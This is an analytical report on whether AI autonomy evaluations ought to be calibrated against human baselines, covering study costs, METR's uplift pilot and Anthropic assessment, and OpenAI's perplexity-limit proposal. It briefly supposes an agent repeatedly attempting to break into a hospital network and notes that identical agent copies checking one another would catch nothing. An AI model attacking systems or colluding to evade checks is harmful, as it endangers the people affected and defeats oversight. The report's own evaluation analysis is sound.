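Someone who gives up early has less time to make mistakes, so errors in an unfinished attempt should be divided by fewer hours. If an agent stops at a stage that people usually reach five hours into a 20-hour task, its errors should be divided by five, not 20. Employers can also use the error rate per task to estimate how many errors to expect in the whole job.

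### What one study would cost

Take a study with 30 tasks that each take an expert about 20 hours. With three experts per task at $250 an hour, it would cost 30 × 3 × 20 × $250, or $450,000, for 90 attempts. If 18 attempts fail, the human failure rate is 20%, with a simple 95% interval of

0.20 ± 1.96 × √(0.20 × 0.80 / 90) = 0.20 ± 0.083

The true rate could therefore be anywhere from about 12% to 28%. Even this is too narrow, because it treats the attempts as independent, and three attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together. Statisticians allow for this by calculating an effective sample size:

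n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of attempts, m is the number per task, and ρ is the correlation between attempts at the same task. With m = 3 and ρ = 0.5, the 90 attempts give only as much information as 45 independent ones, and the interval widens to 8–32%.

Suppose an agent makes 90 attempts at the same tasks, with the same correlation, and fails 30% of those attempts. A simple interval for the ten-point difference in failure rates runs from 8 points in the agent's favour to 28 points in the people's favour. The study would have cost almost half a million dollars without showing whether the people or the agent was more reliable. The interval would be narrower if the people and the agent failed the same tasks, because researchers could then compare them task by task.

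Measuring a 20% failure rate to within five points would take about 246 independent attempts, costing $1.23 million. With three experts per task and a ρ of 0.5, it would take twice as many attempts. Cowley and colleagues could afford 50 responses per trial because their trials were short and they paid about $15 an hour. Fifty experts on one 20-hour task would cost $250,000.

A better way to measure how often people fail would be to spend the $450,000 on 90 different tasks, with one expert attempting each. No two attempts would share a task, so they would no longer be correlated and the interval would return to 12% to 28%, though someone would have to write 60 more tasks. But each task length would then depend on one person's time, which Barry found to be an imprecise measure, so having more people per task is better for measuring how long tasks take.

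Errors within attempts take less data to measure precisely than failures do, because there are more of them. At 0.15 per hour, people would lose track about 270 times in 1,800 hours of work. If these events were independent, the 95% interval for the rate would be about 0.13 to 0.17, or 12% either way. The interval for the failure rate is 41% either way, even if all 90 attempts are independent. A few careless people could account for many of the errors, which would make the estimate less precise, but counting errors would still be much more informative than counting failures alone.

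That work would add to the cost. Two coders each watching 1,800 hours of recordings at four times normal speed would need 900 hours in total, which would cost $90,000 at $100 an hour. If all 18 failed attempts ran to the 40-hour limit, the extra expert time would cost another $90,000.

### METR's fixed-task pilot

A study can save money by using a single task. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (Bravansky and Mahamud, 30 November 2026) describes a pilot in which every participant tried to speed up the same script for fine-tuning (further training) an existing AI model. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours of active working time.

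Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Everyone did the same task, so participants could not withhold the tasks best suited to AI, as some developers had done in METR's earlier experiments. Both groups had AI, so nobody had reason to decline because they might have to work without it.

The pilot does not compare people with agents. Nobody worked without AI and no agent worked alone, so it provides no human baseline or measure of autonomy. Participants with Fable 5 could have been faster because it made fewer mistakes, had better ideas or kept them waiting less, so the speed-up is weak evidence about errors. The pilot also used only one task, so the result may not apply to other research, and active human time does not include the cost of running the models.

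The 1.8 speed-up also depends on when the Opus 4.6 group reached its final result. If it did so after five hours rather than eight, the fair comparison would be 5 hours with 4.4, a speed-up of only 1.1. Publishing each group's progress over time would settle this.

The forum post *we need to get serious about uplift studies* proposes using many fixed tasks instead of one. It estimates that testing each new model would cost about $10,000 for 50 tasks that take a person with AI an average of one hour each, and perhaps ten times as much with specialists. But the proposal relies on estimates of how long people would take without AI, which is also a weakness of METR's longest tasks.

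METR's design would become a matched comparison if it added two groups, participants working without AI and agents working alone. Paying 20 experts $250 an hour to work without AI for eight hours each would cost $40,000. Some might drop out after learning that they couldn't use AI, so the researchers would have to report how many left each group.

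## Should autonomy evaluations be calibrated against humans?

Paying experts to attempt long tasks can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, so evaluators need a good reason to do it. Evaluators use people's times to label the tasks, and the case for measuring those times is separate from the case for measuring how often people succeed.

### The case for a human rate

Evaluators need a human success rate to tell whether an agent's 50% success rate is poor or ordinary. If professionals nearly always finish the same tasks, 50% is a serious shortfall, but if half of them fail, the agent is doing about as well as the people an employer could hire.

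Fixed reliability targets may also require more of agents than people achieve. METR's success curve for its human baseliners, extrapolated far beyond its data, gives people a 14% chance of finishing a 40-hour task and a 7% chance of finishing a one-month task (167 working hours). To have a one-month horizon, an agent needs a 50% success rate on tasks of that length, about seven times the extrapolated human rate.

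Most companies would not survive if their staff failed 93% of month-long projects, so the curve can't describe ordinary work. Witkin quotes HCAST as saying that people mostly attempt tasks that they and their employer are very confident they can do. But workers keep their success rates high partly by turning down unsuitable jobs and asking for help. A fair human baseline would let people do both, and their success rate would still be below 100%.

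Decisions about replacing or supervising workers depend on how agents compare with humans. Suppose a programmer botches 8% of jobs and an agent botches 12%, each failure costs $2,000, and the agent saves $200 a job in wages. Failures then cost an average of $160 a job with the programmer and $240 with the agent. Switching to the agent adds $80 in failure costs and saves $200 in wages, so the employer gains $120 a job. An employer who ignored the programmer's failures would set the full $240 against the $200 saved and wrongly expect a loss. This example assumes that both kinds of failure are equally costly, which an employer should check, since an agent's mistakes may be harder to notice.

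Human times could also let evaluators predict an agent's performance on a new task without testing it on that task. In a July survey of capability measures (METR, 2026), Tom Cunningham points out that this would work if the agent's horizon were stable across tasks. But horizons differ greatly between fields, so for now such predictions are safest for work similar to METR's own tasks.

### The case against

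The danger from an agent depends on what it can do, regardless of how often people fail at the same task. If an agent can break into a hospital's network in one attempt out of five, the hospital is in just as much danger even if human experts also fail four times out of five. The agent can also keep trying, and ten independent attempts would give it an 89% chance of getting in at least once.

Defenders of human comparisons can reply that a risk assessment should estimate how much an agent adds to what attackers can already do. They are right, but for that purpose, how many people have the skill, what they charge and how long they take matter much more than how often they fail.

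Agents also run in many copies, whose errors may coincide. Suppose 1,000 workers each have a 1% chance of making a certain mistake today. On average ten of them make it, whether they are people or agents. The variance of that number is

np(1 − p)(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of workers, p is the chance of the mistake and ρ is the correlation between any two workers. With no correlation, the standard deviation is about 3, so a day with 30 mistakes is almost unheard of. With a correlation of 0.1 it is about 32. If the copies behave identically, nothing happens on 99 days out of 100 and all 1,000 fail on the other. A second copy that checks the first copy's work would then catch nothing.

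People also make the same errors as one another, for instance when they all follow the same faulty manual. The objection therefore supports measuring how often errors coincide as well as how often they occur, for both people and agents. A human-level average error rate is weak reassurance for anyone planning to run thousands of copies of an agent.

Another objection is that human performance has no single value. Contractors took several times as long as maintainers on METR's own code, and results also vary with pay and the AI tools people use. Evaluators can deal with skill and pay by stating which people they tested and how they paid them, just as they state which version of a model they ran. AI help is harder to deal with because employers need baselines made with current tools, while tracking long-term trends requires separate baselines made without them.

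Long baselines may also be too expensive and slow to keep pace with models. A 160-hour task takes a month of full-time work, during which models keep improving. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) calculates that one attempt at such a task would cost at least $8,000 at METR's minimum rate of $50 an hour. He expects many programmers would have to quit their jobs to take part.

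But once people have timed a task, evaluators can reuse that time for every later model until agents succeed at the task almost every time. A few well-measured long tasks could also improve the estimates a good deal. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing one task might have changed the early estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. The shortage of willing experts is a more serious limit than money.

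### Are longer tasks harder, and by how much?

Inioluwa Deborah Raji, who studies AI evaluation, doubts that a task is harder just because it takes longer. Proofreading a long book takes weeks but needs little ingenuity, while most players may fail to solve a ten-minute chess problem. If longer tasks aren't necessarily harder, a longer time horizon may show only that an agent can keep working.

METR answers with evidence that, on its tasks, human time predicts AI success on average, though unevenly. It also does not count large amounts of repetitive work as long tasks. This answer holds only for the kinds of task METR has tested, and Raji's doubt remains a good reason not to say that an agent with twice the horizon can do work that is twice as hard. Lee divides GPT-5's three hours by GPT-2's two seconds to get tasks 5,400 times "harder", and is right to put that word in quotation marks.

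Gregory Lewis (2026) objects in *General capability* that no scale of AI capability has equal units. On an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, one more unit always means the same increase. Without such a scale, researchers can say that one model is better than another, but not how much better, or whether progress is speeding up.

Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had one of 719. If those minutes are taken literally, the 426-minute increase would be a bigger advance than all progress from the beginning of computing to Opus 4.5. On a logarithmic scale, the same increase is 1.3 doublings, a tenth of the roughly 13 doublings from GPT-2 to Opus 4.5. Both comparisons use the same measurements, which don't show which scale is right.

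Lewis suspects that the time people need for a task grows exponentially with its difficulty. A task slightly beyond someone's ability may take them ten times as long, so steady improvement in AI would show up as exponential growth in horizons. He notes that a model's horizon doubles with each gain of about six percentage points in the share of METR's tasks it completes.

This argument undermines claims that one model is "twice as capable" as another. It is a much weaker objection to calibrating against humans, because many decisions require only a ranking or a threshold, such as whether an agent can do a certain job as well as the current staff. An hour of work also has practical value even if it isn't a fixed amount of ability. Lewis recommends arguing about specific questions in their own units where possible, and considers economic measures the least bad summary. His objection also applies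 to the main alternatives to human time, so it doesn't give a reason to prefer them.

### Measures that do without a human baseline

The simplest alternative is to measure absolute reliability. Cunningham's survey describes counting the "nines" of reliability with the formula −log₁₀(1 − p), where p is the chance of success. A success rate of 90% scores 1, 99% scores 2 and 99.9% scores 3, so each additional point means a tenth as many failures. This suits work where the acceptable failure rate depends on the damage a failure does. However, high reliability takes a lot of testing to demonstrate. An agent would need about 3,000 independent attempts without a failure to establish, with 95% confidence, that it fails less than once in 1,000 attempts.

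Evaluators can also estimate difficulty from AI results alone. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines scores from about 50 benchmarks. It uses item-response theory, as Nguyen and Fithian did for METR's tasks, and assumes that

score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α sets how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones, and σ is the logistic function. If α is 1, a model that scores 88% on a benchmark is three units above one that scores 27%.

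The index needs no baseliners and can cover models from many developers. But as Lewis explains, its units come from the choice of σ, and other curves fit the scores about as well. New benchmarks can also change the scale. Lewis found that benchmarks released from 2024 onwards separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as earlier ones. Many of them test mathematics and coding, which suit the reasoning models that appeared around the same time. He thinks this might explain the acceleration the index shows in 2024, though he calls his evidence far from conclusive.

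Uplift trials directly measure how much AI improves people's productivity. But in its follow-up trial, METR (2026) found that 30% to 50% of developers withheld some tasks from the study because they did not want to do them without AI.

Surveys avoid this problem but have others. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, asking how much more value they created with AI rather than how much faster they worked. The two measures can differ because AI changes which jobs people take on. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard that would have taken far longer by hand, but the dashboard may not be worth that extra time. In May, METR (2026) judged that a staff survey in an Anthropic risk report provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its sample size and how it framed its questions.

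### METR's assessment inside Anthropic

Evaluators can also look inside a laboratory for the effects of AI on its research, as METR did at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. METR interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use.

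METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, which had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

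METR, which made human time the best-known measure of AI ability, thus based its main public estimate here on an index that uses no human times. Access to unreleased models mattered more. Mowshowitz (*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026) points out that someone who saw only the public models could argue that progress jumped once and otherwise kept the same pace, but the internal models rule this out.

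Lewis's objection applies to "twice as fast". Suppose the index rose by 1 point a month before October 2025 and by 1.9 points a month afterwards. If each later point represents half as much ability as an earlier one, ability grew at 0.95 times its former rate, so it did not accelerate. If each represents twice as much, ability grew 3.8 times as fast. The index can't distinguish these cases, so the estimate depends on the other evidence, much of which is secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

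METR's tentative view is that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it. But nobody has compared Anthropic's research with the same research done without AI, so the 80% is a judgment. Counts of output don't establish the figure either. Anthropic reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code a day as before AI. In METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that under standard economic assumptions this implies that individual researchers have become more than twice as productive, a much smaller gain than eightfold.

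These uncertainties matter because Anthropic ties safety commitments to the pace of its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's public risk report in August described the speed-up from AI as "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just under 2 and described a higher figure as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Analytical choices can move an estimate from 1.1 to 2.9, so the difference between 1.97 and 2 is too small to decide whether a company needs stronger safeguards.

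### A limit relative to people

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's abilities grow. A company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The proposal does not specify the first limit or who would check compliance.

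OpenAI suggests perplexity as the measure, which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed the week before. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next fragment of a text. A model with a perplexity of 2 is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely fragments. Companies usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, and a lower loss means better predictions. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives OpenAI's loss on its private code as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, a perplexity of 2.7. Models began to solve open mathematical problems at a loss of about 0.76, a perplexity of 2.1.

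Perplexity is a strange choice for a limit defined relative to people, because it has no human reference point. Measuring a programmer's perplexity would not help much, since someone can write excellent code without being good at guessing the next piece of someone else's code. The link to open mathematical problems allows a rough comparison with people, but OpenAI could identify it only after the models had reached that level.

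Perplexity does have one advantage over many human-based measures, because it still works when no person can do the task. An expenditure horizon, for example, has no finite value if the agent beats people at every budget. Cunningham notes that the ratio of human cost to agent cost for the same result would remain useful, but calculating it requires a result people can still achieve.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. He published Anthropic's loss figures but said companies' scales are not comparable because each uses its own code. His main objection is that perplexity measures only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Companies facing a limit on pretraining would put more effort into reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards successful outputs, and he thinks this could be more dangerous. The Rupture Brief cites his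 comparison of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, which both have a loss of about 0.904 but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index.

A shared test text would solve the first problem but not the second. Two models with the same loss can differ greatly in what they can do, so a limit on perplexity alone would not reliably limit capabilities. Kaplan also proposed placing outside evaluators inside companies to test finished models directly, though the METR study shows that such access doesn't guarantee that the public will see the evidence.

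### Which decisions need which human measure?

| Purpose | Human times | Human success and error rates | Other evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | Yes, measured the same way throughout | Mainly to correct the times | Trends from several suites of tasks |
| Deployment | Useful for choosing tasks | Yes, for whoever does the job now | Absolute reliability and the cost of failures |
| Risk thresholds | Useful for describing difficulty | Usually not | Direct tests of dangerous abilities, repeated attempts and many copies |
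| Labour substitution | Yes, from workers who know the job | Yes, with the tools they normally use | Wages, AI costs, and the cost of checking and correction |

Overestimating all human times by the same factor doesn't change the doubling time, so a forecaster can tolerate it, but the error could badly mislead an employer. If a job labelled eight hours takes the company's own staff two hours, an agent that does it saves only two hours of wages, however reliable it is.

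Matching human performance can be too low or too high a standard for deployment. The human failure rate describes the current alternative, but the acceptable rate depends on the consequences of failure. A hospital might reject an agent that makes as many dosing errors as its nurses, because the agent would repeat the same error on every ward. A small charity with no programmer might use an agent that fails far more often than a professional, provided someone can tell when it has failed.

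Human failure rates matter least for risk thresholds. Human times can still make a threshold easier to understand, since "work that takes an expert team a month" means more to a regulator than a score of 142.5. But waiting for a matched human comparison before acting on a dangerous ability could delay a company's response by months without changing its decision.
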